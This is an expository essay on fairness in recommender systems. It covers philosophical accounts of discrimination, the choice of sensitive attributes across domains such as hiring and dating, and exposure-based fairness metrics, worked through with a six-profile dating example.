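Harm doesn't explain every case of wrongful discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical woman whose boss fires her because he dislikes women. She never learns his motive, and she finds a better-paid job. She is no worse off, but he still seems to have wronged her. Hellman argues that discrimination wrongs people when it demeans them. Given how employers have treated women in the past, firing someone for being a woman expresses the view that she is worth less, whether or not the boss intended it. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would not express that view.

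Hellman adds that only someone with power over another person can demean them by discriminating. Moreau disagrees, and gives the example of a male student who keeps a female classmate out of a study group because of her sex. The dispute hardly matters for platforms, because they have power over the people they rank.

A more serious objection concerns a tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means. If nobody is hurt and he meant no harm, it's hard to say what was wrong with using the word, which suggests that social meaning matters only through harm or bad attitudes. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that demeaning treatment can do a harm of its own, because it denies people recognition of who they are.

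The idea helps a team notice representational harms, even if philosophers never settle this question. It applies best where people can see the sorting, as with a race filter or an insulting label. If the software ranks someone fortieth in a list that nobody else sees, that person has received no message, though they may have other grounds for complaint.

Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that no single account is likely to explain all wrongful discrimination, and that the main accounts explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain standard cases. Moreau accepts that discrimination can wrong people in more than one way. It may keep a group in a subordinate position, make people weigh one of their own attributes as a drawback in every decision, or deny them something they need to take a full part in society. A team doesn't have to pick one theory, but it should write down which reason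 supports which attribute, because different reasons can lead to different fairness goals.

### Two hard cases: a small following and conventional attractiveness

Hardly any anti-discrimination statute lists a creator's small following or a dater's looks. The best argument for checking whether a system treats creators with small followings fairly is that the size of a following is partly irrelevant, since it reflects luck as well as quality. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) cites empirical and theoretical work in which early random differences in popularity grow through social influence and recommendation. Creators can make better videos, but they can't control that early luck. The harm can be serious, since limited exposure can keep new providers from entering a market or drive them out, as *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) notes.

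The other reasons give little support for counting a small following as a relevant attribute. It is barely salient outside the platform, and the disadvantage doesn't spread to other areas of life. Landlords, for example, don't reject tenants for having few followers. Creators with few followers have no shared history of oppression, and a low position in a feed doesn't demean them.

Small creators' complaint is more about a badly run competition. It supports the goal adopted in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, that creators of similar quality should get similar engagement, but not equal exposure for small and large creators as groups. Equal exposure would be an odd goal anyway, since some creators will always have the smallest followings. A small following can also be a proxy for another attribute, such as gender. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists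 the under-representation of female artists among the inequalities that popularity bias reinforces. A team worried about that should measure gender directly.

The argument from accumulation is much stronger for attractiveness. Widdows (2026), in *Lookism*, cites an estimate that good-looking men earn 17 per cent more than bad-looking men, and that the gap among women is 12 per cent. Teachers expect attractive pupils to do better, and courts are less likely to convict attractive defendants. Khaitan thinks that attractiveness, unlike eye colour, could merit legal protection because being unattractive brings lasting disadvantage.

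People also have limited control over their looks. Some can change them through surgery, and Widdows reports that women in South Korea and the US give competition for jobs as a key reason for having it, but nobody should need surgery to be treated fairly. It is less clear whether looks are salient. They affect how people treat each other everywhere, but they vary by degree, and few people think of themselves as belonging to a group of unattractive people. An app that displayed attractiveness scores would demean people with low scores, while a hidden ranking would be less likely to do so.

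Looks are irrelevant to most jobs, so a hiring team has good reason to check whether candidates' photos affect their ranking, or to remove the photos. In dating, looks are part of what most people want, and an app that ignored them would recommend badly. (Liu argues in *No Fats, Femmes, or Asians* that some daters' tastes are open to moral criticism, but that is a separate matter.) A dating team can still check whether the app adds to the disadvantage that users' tastes already create. For example, if tastes differ but the app shows everyone the same most-Liked profiles, it puts other profiles at a disadvantage that users' own choices would not have produced.

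Attractiveness can also be a proxy for race. Widdows mentions a US army rule against hair that stood out more than two inches from the scalp, which she calls racism mediated through appearance. A team that groups daters by how attractive others find them should therefore check the racial make-up of those groups.

### Groups that only the algorithm can see

Creators and daters usually have some idea of what is holding them back, but Wachter is concerned with people who have none, because an algorithm has put them in a group they can neither see nor leave. Some of these groups, such as dog owners or video gamers, have ordinary names, but no statute lists them. Others have no name because the software has grouped people by pixels in their photos or by how they move a mouse. Wachter reports that Dutch insurers charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A,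 and that job applicants did better if they applied through Chrome than through a default browser such as Safari.

Race is hard or impossible to change because of birth and biology. Wachter uses "artificial immutability" for attributes that people cannot change because of how a system works, and she gives five sources of it:

- **Opacity:** people don't know that the group exists, or that they are in it.
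- **Vagueness:** they know that online behaviour counts, say, but not which behaviour is good.
- **Instability:** the criteria change as the model learns.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the data come from things people do without deciding to, such as moving their eyes.
- **Lack of a social concept:** the group matches no idea that people have, so nobody could set out to join or leave it.

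Publishing the criteria would solve only part of the problem, because a job applicant who learns that the software tracks her eye movements still can't do much to change them.

Wachter argues that these groups deserve protection because the harm is the same. Someone who is denied a loan loses the same opportunity whether the reason was race or choice of browser, and has little control over the outcome in either case. But she concedes that algorithmic groups generally fail the traditional tests. They have no history of oppression and are rarely salient. Many exist only briefly, so membership doesn't follow a person from the job market to the housing market as race does. This concession is significant because if different people lose each time, they are unlucky individuals rather than a disadvantaged group. There is little evidence so far that any purely algorithmic group loses persistently.

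Artificial immutability is also too common to help a team choose attributes. Many recommenders represent each user as a long list of numbers learned from behaviour, and nobody can name most of what those numbers capture. Every user therefore belongs to a great many such groups. Wachter does not settle when using these groups is justified. As a remedy, she proposes a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require companies to show in advance that their data are an acceptable basis for an inference, and that the inference is relevant and reliable.

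That remedy fits recommenders better than a longer list of attributes would. If some creators lose most of their audience after a ranking change and nobody can explain why, they can reasonably demand stable criteria that they can understand, but "creators hurt by the change" is not a useful sensitive attribute. The team can instead find the individuals who do badly month after month and look for what they have in common. If the same people also lose out on other platforms, their claim starts to resemble that of a historic group. Wachter accepts that video gamers could qualify if they began to suffer lasting harm.

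### Which attributes matter in which domain

How much each reason matters depends on what the recommender distributes. A job affects income and much else in a person's life, so a hiring team should check an attribute on weaker evidence than a music team would need. The table applies the reasons to six domains, mainly from the point of view of the people or businesses the system recommends.

| Domain | Attributes to check first | Why | Attributes that depend on the case |
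|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Race, gender, age, disability, sexual orientation | A record of exclusion; losing a job does damage in other areas of life | Caste, where employers recognise it |
| Dating | Race, disability, age | Groups that lose out elsewhere may lose out again; a hidden ranking can magnify users' preferences | Caste, where families match by it; sexual orientation, which the app needs for matching but which may affect quality of service |
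| Music | Gender, country, language, popularity | Women and small national industries often start with a low share; early luck grows | Race, where a genre or its promoters have excluded people |
| Microlending | Country, gender, business size | Borrowers have few other sources of credit; lenders may favour familiar places and trades | Caste and disability, where local lenders exclude people |
| Social video | Race, disability, sexual orientation, language, popularity | Visibility brings income and a public voice; early luck grows | Gender and age, depending on the type of content |
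| Shopping | Business size, country, popularity | Small or distant sellers may never get enough exposure to prove themselves | Race or gender of the owner, where the site displays it |

A team can't just copy another company's list of attributes, because the ones that matter differ by country. Indian matrimonial sites commonly ask for caste, and a team there that checked only race and gender would miss one of the main grounds on which people are excluded. In many other countries, a team that checked for caste would have almost nobody to compare.

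The attributes that count for users can differ from those that count for providers on the same service. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* cites studies that found users received unequal service depending on their language, gender and age. In online shopping, a user's location may matter more than any attribute of the seller, since Wachter reports that people in rural areas have paid more than people in cities.

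### What researchers actually measure

Published research covers only a small part of that table. Work on fairness to users mostly relies on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from a research site at the University of Minnesota, according to the systematic survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023). Two versions of MovieLens record users' gender, age and occupation, and most of the studies in the survey use datasets with those attributes. Of nine datasets for fairness research listed in *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), eight record gender, seven age, two country and one occupation, and none records race.

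Researchers often use gender and age, probably more because the data is easy to get than because the law protects them. Websites often ask for age and gender when people register, and far fewer ask about race, disability or religion. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) gives anti-discrimination law as the reason, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the law protects race at least as widely and race hardly appears in the data.

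Researchers also borrow data from other fields. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit records, as a dataset for fairness in recommendation. One experiment it describes used the records to produce fair rankings for four groups defined by sex and age (above or below 35).

On the provider side, popularity is the easiest attribute to study because researchers can calculate it from any record of users' behaviour. *User-Side Realization* (2024) treats films, songs and products with fewer than 50 interactions as "protected" groups, as well as films released before 1990. These groupings are reasonable for testing an algorithm, but the word "protected" suggests a moral or legal claim that a cutoff of 50 does not support. A product team that copied the threshold would be promising fairness to a group defined for an experiment.

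The survey of fairness to users points out that career recommendation would show the ethical stakes better than film recommendation does, but suitable datasets are scarce. A hiring or dating team that takes its attributes from the research literature is therefore likely to use the ones a film site collected from its members around 2000. Lack of data on race makes race harder to measure, but it doesn't weaken the case for including it.

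### How finely to divide a group

After choosing an attribute, a team has to choose its categories, and that choice can determine what the team finds. In *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022) studied how recommenders treat films and books from different parts of the world. The films in their MovieLens data came from more than 60 countries, but over 60 per cent of them came from the United States, and those films received around 70 per cent of the ratings.

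In earlier work, the researchers had divided films into those from the main producing country, the United States, and those from everywhere else. They adjusted the recommendation lists so that American films' share of recommendations matched their share of the data. This stopped the recommender from over-promoting American films, but it did not determine which other films would benefit. When Gómez and colleagues divided the films by continent, they found that the adjustment still left disparities, and that continents with a smaller share of the data did worse.

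They chose continents rather than countries because a short list has no room to give 60 countries their shares, and trying to do so would have made the recommendations much worse for users. But film-makers from the same continent don't necessarily have a joint claim to exposure. If Japanese films fill Asia's share, Nepalese film-makers gain nothing. *Bringing Equity to Coarse and Fine-Grained Provider Groups in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that when researchers consider only coarse groups, leading models under-recommend the finer groups inside them. Its proposed method adjusts the lists at both levels.

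The reason for choosing an attribute can help a team choose the categories. If the team chose country because small film industries struggle for attention, it could group countries by industry size, which would put Nepal with other small producers instead of with Japan. If the reason is that users look down on films from a particular region, the region is the better category.

Checking one attribute at a time can also miss people who are disadvantaged by a combination of attributes. Ekstrand and colleagues refer to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality, the idea that such combinations can bring harms of their own. For example, if an employer promotes Black men and white women but not Black women, comparing employees by race and then by gender might show only modest gaps.

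Courts have not always recognised such claims. In Parris v. Trinity College Dublin (2016), a pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension only to partners who had entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. David Parris could not meet this condition because Ireland did not yet allow same-sex civil partnerships when he turned 60. The EU's Court of Justice held that age and sexual orientation could not be combined into a new category of discrimination when he had not established discrimination on either ground alone. A team that sets its own rules can still check whether its system treats people with a particular combination of attributes unfairly.

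*FairRec* (2023) describes a test that forms a group for every possible combination of attribute values and reports the largest gap between any two groups on a chosen measure. The number of groups grows quickly, since two genders, six age bands and ten occupations already make 120. A test on 840 users would then have an average of only seven in each group.

With groups that small, chance alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a recommender gives every user a 40 per cent chance of getting a useful suggestion, whatever their group. In a group of seven, the probability that nobody gets one is 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3 per cent. Across 120 groups of seven, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one group scores zero, and the largest gap between groups would then make a fair system look very unfair.

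A team can reduce false alarms by testing only the combinations it has a reason to worry about and by pooling several months of data. It should also publish the size of each group next to its score. It should list the groups that were too small to judge, because readers may otherwise assume that the team checked them and found no problem.

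## Measuring fairness to the people and items recommended

Once a team has chosen its attributes, it can measure how each group of providers fares in the recommendations. Most metrics start from exposure but differ in what they compare it with. Each comparison rests on a moral assumption about what entitles a provider to attention, so a list can pass one metric and fail another. An example with six dating profiles shows how this happens.

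### From ranks to exposure

Researchers convert rank into exposure using a position discount, a number that shrinks further down the list because fewer users look there. The usual choice is 1/log2(1 + rank), borrowed from methods for scoring search engines. It gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.36 for sixth. *What's in a Query* (2025), a paper on fair ranking, still uses a discount of this form.

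A system may show a profile at different ranks on different occasions. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, therefore define exposure as an average over the ranks a profile might hold:

exposure of profile i = sum over all ranks j of (probability that i appears at rank j) × (discount at rank j)

A group's average exposure is the total exposure of its members divided by their number.

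Suppose a dating app always shows the same six profiles in order of relevance, which here means the estimated chance that a user who looks at a profile will Like it.

| Rank | Group | Exposure | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.000 | 0.38 |
| 2 | A | 0.631 | 0.30 |
| 3 | B | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A | 0.431 | 0.22 |
| 5 | B | 0.387 | 0.16 |
| 6 | B | 0.356 | 0.13 |

Group A has a mean exposure of 0.687 and a mean relevance of 0.30, compared with 0.414 and 0.18 for Group B.

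These exposure figures depend heavily on the discount. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses a steeper discount in its experiments, with each place getting half the attention of the place above. With that discount, the same list gives group B 21 per cent of group A's average exposure instead of 60 per cent. The discount may well differ between an app that shows one profile at a time and a page that shows twenty candidates. A team can estimate its own discount from an experiment, as Singh and Joachims point out.

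### Equal exposure for each group

Demographic parity, applied to rankings, is the requirement that groups have the same average exposure:

average exposure of A = average exposure of B

A team needs only the ranks and group labels to check parity. In the example, 0.414 divided by 0.687 is 0.60, so parity fails.

Parity makes sense if the groups have equal claims to attention, or if the team doesn't trust the measurements that suggest otherwise. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, links parity to the view that bias predating the ranking makes people's measured performance differ from their true effort. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) mostly argue for a different goal, but they recommend equal attention where a team suspects bias and can't confidently correct it. They also recommend it where relevance shouldn't affect the ranking, as in a list of election candidates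 on an information site.

No fixed list of these six profiles can score 1. The best possible score is 0.90, with one group at ranks 1, 5 and 6 and the other at ranks 2, 3 and 4. The worst is 0.55, with one group in all the top three places. A score of 0.60 is therefore close to the bottom of the range, and a team that required 0.95 would reject every fixed list. Rampisela found that researchers often propose and reuse fairness measures without working out which recommendations would produce the best and worst scores. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, note that a team has to set a metric's thresholds before it measures anything. That is hard to do sensibly without knowing the range.

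An app can achieve exact parity by varying the list. Singh and Joachims calculate how often each profile should appear at each rank to give users the most relevant results that the fairness rule allows. Their software then draws lists at random with those frequencies. For the six profiles, the best solution uses two lists. Both put the top profiles of the two groups in the first two places, followed by the profiles with relevance 0.30, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.22, in that order. Group B's top profile comes first about 55 per cent of the time.

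Users would Like about 4 per cent fewer profiles than before. The group A member with a relevance of 0.22 now comes last, below two members of group B whom users are less likely to Like. That person could reasonably object that parity between groups has made the ranking less fair to individuals.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

A team that accepts the relevance estimates can instead require each group to get the same exposure per unit of relevance:

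average exposure of A ÷ mean relevance of A = average exposure of B ÷ mean relevance of B

The ratio is 0.687/0.30 for group A and 0.414/0.18 for group B. Both are about 2.3, so the list that failed parity passes this test.

The moral assumption is that relevance measures what a provider deserves. Biega and colleagues explicitly call relevance a proxy for "worthiness" in a given search, and they assume that the system's estimates are in line with true relevance. If prejudice lowered group B's relevance from 0.30 to 0.18, the resulting exposure gap would count as fair under the metric, even though prejudice caused all of it. How serious this is depends on what relevance represents, which differs between recruiting and dating searches.

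Sorting by relevance doesn't guarantee proportional exposure, because a ranking can turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in attention. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men take the top three places, and the women get 45 per cent less exposure on average, although their mean relevance is only 0.03 lower. (Singh and Joachims report 30 per cent, but the position discount they use gives 45.) Proportionality corrects this magnification but not the relevance scores themselves, and they acknowledge that the 0.03 difference could come from a few prejudiced employers.

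Singh and Joachims's "disparate treatment" constraint has little to do with the legal concept of that name. A system can use race directly and still satisfy the constraint, and a system with no information about race can violate it.

Sometimes no ranking can satisfy the rule. With three profiles in each group, one group can have at most 1.8 times the average exposure of the other. If group A's mean relevance were 0.40 and group B's were still 0.18, proportionality would require a ratio of 2.2. Group B would then count as over-exposed even if it held the bottom three places. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group, which widens the range of possible ratios.

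#### Counting Likes instead of views

A provider may care more about getting responses than about being seen. Singh and Joachims therefore add a version based on expected clicks, which they estimate by multiplying each item's exposure by its relevance. Each group's expected click rate must be proportional to its mean relevance. In the dating example, the average group A profile can expect 0.221 Likes each time the app shows the list, and the average group B profile can expect 0.078. Dividing these figures by each group's mean relevance gives 0.74 for A and 0.43 for B, so the list fails because the two ratios are not equal.

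It fails because relevance affects Likes twice: a group B profile is seen less often, and the people who see it Like it less often. Dividing by relevance removes only one of these effects, leaving the group's average exposure, weighted toward its more relevant members. The click-based rule is therefore much closer to equal exposure than to proportional exposure, even though its formula looks like the proportional one.

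#### Proportionality for individuals

Biega and colleagues apply proportionality to each person rather than each group. In the example, exposure per unit of relevance ranges from 1.96 for the group A member at rank 4 to 2.74 for the group B member at rank 6. Proportionality can therefore hold between groups but fail between individuals. If every individual has the same ratio, however, every group does too.

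Since a single list can hardly satisfy this, Biega and colleagues add up each person's attention and relevance over many lists and measure unfairness as the sum of the differences:

unfairness = sum over all people of |total attention − total relevance|

Both quantities are scaled to make them comparable. The software reorders each new list to make up for earlier shortfalls as far as it can without letting that list's quality fall below a minimum standard.

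Summing exposure over many lists can hide a bad correction. A hiring platform could make up for a nurse's low exposure by showing her to recruiters looking for engineers, which would correct her total without bringing her any closer to a job. Ekstrand and colleagues describe this weakness and a similar one in group metrics, where a platform can meet a group's total by showing its least suitable members. They also doubt that averaging over time is acceptable in recruitment, where each list of candidates may have to be fair by itself. A candidate whom one employer never saw does not benefit when the next employer sees other members of her group.

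### Equal exposure among comparable providers

Conditional demographic parity is a compromise that accepts one reason for unequal exposure and rejects the rest. The team picks an attribute that it considers a legitimate reason, such as years of experience in hiring, and requires parity among people with the same value of it. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives the rule for yes-or-no decisions, where R is the decision, S the legitimate attribute and A the sensitive one:

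Pr(R = yes | S = s, A = a) = Pr(R = yes | S = s, A = b), for every value s and all groups a and b

For a ranking, the team uses average exposure instead of the probability of a yes. According to *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), the idea dates from 2011, and measuring departures from it requires comparing the groups at every level of the legitimate attribute. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of EU non-discrimination law, proposes a measure of this kind as a statistical "gold standard".

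Suppose the dating team decides that recent activity justifies more exposure, since a Like sent to someone who has stopped using the app is wasted. Only the members at ranks 1, 2 and 3 were active this week. Group B's average exposure is 61 per cent of group A's among active members and 86 per cent among inactive members. Activity therefore explains some of the gap lower down the list but hardly any at the top.

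But the comparison at the top involves only two people from group A and one from group B. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that groups shrink quickly as a team adds conditions, and recommend the metric mainly where people's claims depend on exactly one measurable attribute. In those cases, the metric reduces the usefulness of the recommendations less than plain parity does.

The choice of attribute can also determine the result, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a review, warns that a decision-maker can use that choice to game the metric. A dating team that compared only people with the same number of past Likes could make most racial gaps disappear, because the Likes already reflect users' racial preferences. A hiring team could do the same with recruiters' past clicks. The team should choose an attribute it would defend as a reason for unequal exposure even if the gap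 remained large.

### Distance from a target share

Another family of metrics compares each group's share of total exposure with a target share:

group's share = sum of the discounts at its ranks ÷ sum of the discounts at all ranks

The score is the distance between that share and the target, calculated either as a simple difference or with a statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are. Group B's share in the example is 1.243 divided by 3.305, or 37.6 per cent. Whether that is too low depends on the baseline the team uses to set its target.

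Ekstrand and colleagues list several baselines, including equal shares, the catalogue, the items relevant to the request, society at large and the user's own past consumption. The table applies four of them to the same six profiles, with invented figures for group B's share of each.

| Baseline | Group B's share of it | Verdict on 37.6 per cent of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All members of the app (the catalogue) | 50% | 12 points too little |
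| Members who meet the user's stated criteria (the "qualified") | 40% | 2 points too little |
| Adults in the area (the population) | 30% | 8 points too much |
| People the user has Liked before (past consumption) | 20% | 18 points too much |

A catalogue baseline gives every member an equal claim to exposure but leaves out people who never joined. If a music service or job site has kept a group out, that group's small share of the catalogue becomes the target. A population baseline avoids this, but it may require giving a group with few members more exposure than they can use. In the example, group B is over-represented on the app, so a metric with a population baseline would instead count its members as having too much exposure.

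A baseline of qualified candidates fits hiring better, provided that the qualifications are fair. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), a paper on LinkedIn's tool for recruiters, shows that the choice of baseline determines which fairness goal the software pursues. Matching the gender mix of candidates who fit the recruiter's search achieves roughly equal opportunity for the qualified, while matching the mix of all candidates achieves demographic parity, whatever job the recruiter is filling.

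Fairness can be measured against what each user has consumed in the past, which researchers call calibrated fairness. A music service meets this standard if the artists it recommends to a listener have the same gender mix as those the listener already plays. On a dating app, the same rule would turn each user's past racial preferences into a target, and the app would fail if people of some race made up a larger share of the profiles it showed than of those the user had previously Liked.

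The choice of comparison distribution also matters with real data. In a study of book recommendations that Ekstrand and colleagues summarise, users tended to read more male than female authors, but women made up a larger share of the authors they read than of those in the Library of Congress catalogue. A recommender that matched users' reading would therefore over-represent women relative to the catalogue and under-represent them relative to an equal split. Smith and Beattie observe that changing the comparison distribution can change which fairness constraint a team is evaluating, so two teams that report the same metric may be evaluating different constraints.

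A team also has to decide how far from the target is too far. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a test that checks the top place, the top two, the top three and so on. A list fails if, at any of these points, random selection would rarely have produced so few members of the protected group. With a target of 50 per cent and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, a list of six can fail only if all of its first five places go to the other group. The six profiles, with three from each group, would therefore pass in any order. On lists this short, the test will miss quite serious skews unless the team pools many lists.

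### Expected exposure

Diaz and colleagues start from the principle that items of the same relevance to the same request should get the same exposure on average. A fixed list breaks it whenever two items are equally relevant. Their ideal system puts the most relevant grade of items at the top, the next grade below it, and shuffles the items within each grade every time. The exposure that an item would get from this ideal system is its target, and the metric is the squared distance from it:

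loss = sum over all items of (expected exposure − target exposure)²

To calculate it, a team needs relevance grades, a position discount and a record of how the system's lists vary. In the dating example, suppose the team counts any profile with a relevance above 0.20 as a good match. Four profiles qualify, three from group A and one from group B. If the app shuffled these four, each would have an expected exposure of 0.640, and the other two would have 0.372. The fixed list has a loss of 0.19, mostly because one profile always comes first. Shuffling would raise group B's average exposure from 0.414 to 0.461 without placing a poor match above a good one.

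The moral assumption is that equally good matches have equal claims and that better matches should come first. How much this requires depends on how wide the grades are. If the team puts all six profiles in one grade, every profile has a target of 0.551, which produces demographic parity. If it gives each profile its own grade, the original fixed list counts as perfectly fair. Broad grades seem more honest for people whose estimated relevance differs by less than the error in the estimate.

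The loss in the formula has one part that grows when exposure is concentrated on a few items and another that shrinks when exposure goes to relevant items. More shuffling lowers the first part but usually raises the second. Diaz and colleagues measured this trade-off on data that included 25 million film ratings. Shuffling that used the relevance scores did better than swapping items at random at every level of concentration.

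They also adapted the metric to groups by changing the target, which can reproduce either parity or proportionality. When they trained a web-search model for parity, its score for balancing parity with relevance rose from 0.112 to 0.178. The "demographic" groups in that test were web pages grouped by their prominence in the network of links, so the result shows that the training method works but provides little evidence about race or gender.

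The principle is harder to apply to recommenders than to search engines. Thousands of people may type the same query, but each user of a recommender has more or less unique needs, as Ekstrand and colleagues point out. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) adapts the idea by calculating the actual and target exposure of every item to every user. Those figures also help when platforms expose the wrong members of a group, because a team can calculate how over- or under-exposed each item is before averaging by group. The organisers of a 2022 research competition on fair ranking adopted this method.

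### Pairwise fairness

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, measure errors instead of amounts of exposure. When a user clicks one of two items, the ranking was right if it had placed that item above the other. Pairwise fairness requires the ranking to be right equally often for each group. The version for pairs that mix the groups is:

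Pr(clicked item ranked above unclicked item | clicked from A, unclicked from B) = Pr(clicked item ranked above unclicked item | clicked from B, unclicked from A)

The full definition compares only clicks that led to the same amount of later engagement, such as reading time, so that the metric doesn't reward clickbait.

The moral assumption is that providers have a claim to reach the users who want them, but not to any particular share of attention. A recommender can therefore count as fair to a group that few users want while giving it very little exposure.

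An example from the paper shows why mixed pairs need a separate check. Suppose three items from each group appear in the order A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and the user clicks A1. Then suppose they appear in the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, and the user clicks B1. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, because the clicked item outranks two of the other five. But two of the three items ranked above A1 are from its own group, while all three ranked above B1 are from the other group.

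In the dating example, suppose each user Likes exactly one of the six profiles, with probability proportional to relevance. A Liked profile from group A outranks a randomly chosen profile from group B 92 per cent of the time, but a Liked profile from group B outranks a randomly chosen one from group A only 15 per cent of the time. The list passed proportionality but fails badly on this measure because the app shows everyone the same order, including users who would prefer someone from group B.

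Predictions that are accurate on average for each group can still produce unfair rankings. Suppose an app predicted 0.30 for everyone in group A and 0.18 for everyone in group B, and these matched the groups' actual averages. It would still rank every member of A above every member of B for every user. Beutel and colleagues use the same kind of case to prove that a well-calibrated model can violate pairwise fairness.

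The researchers tested the metric on a large live recommender. For a small fraction of requests, the software showed two randomly chosen candidate items in random order in the second and third positions, so that neither the old ranking nor position bias could affect which one the user clicked. The researchers compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2 per cent of all items, with the rest. In pairs with one item from each group, the ranking was 35.6 per cent more accurate when the user clicked the item from outside the subgroup. After they added a penalty for such differences during training, the gap fell to 2.6 per cent.

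The original model ranked subgroup items above other items in about the same share of pairs as users preferred them. A team checking whether exposure matched users' overall preferences would probably have found nothing wrong, even though the model ranked items poorly for the particular users who wanted subgroup items. The corrected model showed subgroup items more often than their click rate alone would justify. Proportional exposure and pairwise fairness can therefore conflict, at least until the model gets better at telling users apart.

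Pairwise fairness needs group labels only for the sampled items, so checking it takes less labeling than checking most exposure metrics. But it covers only the items that reach the ranking stage. If an earlier stage has discarded most of a group, the remaining members could be ranked perfectly and the metric would show no problem.

### What provider fairness costs users

Moving a less relevant item up a list usually makes the list worse for the user, but the size of the loss varies widely. With the six job applicants, Singh and Joachims found that equal exposure lowered a standard score for ranking quality from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4 per cent. Men and women had almost the same relevance, so their order hardly mattered. They then considered a case in which the women's relevance was between 0.01 and 0.03 and the men's was about 0.81. Equal exposure required the same arrangement as before,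 but it reduced the list's value by about a fifth.

Beutel and colleagues found no change in overall engagement in most of their live tests. This is encouraging, but the subgroup was so small that even a poor correction might not have affected the total. An average over all users also can't show whether any harm fell mostly on a few of them.

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (NeurIPS 2024), study who loses out when recommendations are made fairer. In their model, the platform recommends one item to each user, and a good match benefits the user and the item equally. The platform first maximizes the benefit to the worst-off item, measured relative to what that item would gain if every user saw it. Among the policies that achieve this, it picks the best one for the worst-off user.

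How much users lose from fairness to items depends on how much their tastes differ. Suppose there are two items, and half the users strongly prefer one and half the other. Showing everyone their favourite is then best for both users and items, so users lose nothing. If all users strongly prefer the same item, being as fair as possible to the items means showing each one half the time, and users lose nearly half of what they could have had. Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for two types of user with exactly opposite tastes. Users lose least when the types are equally common, and lose more as one type comes to dominate.

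Users about whom the platform knows little can do much worse. The platform assumes that a new user has average tastes, so it estimates that the user loses little by seeing an unpopular item. Software that has to find an audience for unpopular items will therefore tend to show them to new users. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, without a fairness rule, the worst-off user loses at most half of the achievable benefit because of this lack of knowledge. With the strictest rule, that user can lose almost all of it. This happens even though the software is designed to protect the worst-off user, because it relies on a wrong estimate of what that user likes.

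That proof describes the worst case. The results were milder in an experiment by Greenwood and colleagues, who built a prototype that recommended new computer science papers to researchers based on their earlier work. In samples of 500 researchers and 200 papers, the loss to the worst-off user stayed fairly low until the rule required about 90 per cent of the greatest possible fairness to papers, and then rose steeply. Groups of researchers with similar interests lost more than mixed groups, as the theory predicts.

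The researchers then treated a tenth of the users as if the system had no data on them. These users got poor recommendations with or without the fairness rule, so on average the rule did them no further harm. The test measured benefit by the similarity between texts, not by whether anyone enjoyed a paper, so it is better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for its size on a commercial platform.

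These results suggest that a dating or hiring team should stop short of the strictest possible rule, since the last small gains in fairness may worsen users' recommendations the most. They also give a reason to apply the rule across the whole user base, as Greenwood and colleagues recommend, instead of separately within groups of similar users. Recruiters filling the same kind of job probably agree about candidates more than music listeners agree about songs, so a hiring platform should expect the same degree of fairness to worsen recommendations more than it would on a music service. Before launch, either team can hide some established users' histories from the system and check whether those users start receiving the profiles that nobody else wanted.

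## Measuring fairness to the people who receive recommendations

A ranking can give every group of providers its proper exposure and still serve some users much worse than others. *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2022) distinguishes several goals that a team trying to be fair to users might have.

Researchers most often study equal quality, where recommendations are about as good for one group of users as for another. Equal usability is a separate goal, because good recommendations don't help a blind user whose screen reader can't read the page. Some groups also have needs that most users don't share. Children, for example, need books at their reading level. Ekstrand and Pera also include fair representation, which concerns whether a system stereotypes its users. One version is recommendation independence, which requires that a user's chance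 of seeing a particular item not depend on a sensitive attribute.

These goals can conflict. A bookseller that made its recommendations independent of age would offer the same books to five-year-olds and adults, and so fail to meet the children's needs.

### Equal quality and independence

A team can measure unequal quality as a simple difference:

quality gap = |average quality for group A − average quality for group B|

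Quality here is usually the rate at which users click, or a score that gives more credit for putting relevant items near the top of the list. Independence compares what the groups see, whether or not they like it:

Pr(item recommended | user in A) = Pr(item recommended | user in B), for every item

Suppose a job site has 100 female and 100 male users and shows each user one vacancy, in either nursing or engineering. Eighty of the women want nursing and 20 want engineering, while 80 of the men want engineering and 20 want nursing. The table compares four ways of choosing the vacancy.

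| How the site chooses | Women shown the job they want | Men shown the job they want | Women shown nursing | Men shown nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing for women, engineering for men | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Nursing for everyone | 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each person's own interest | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

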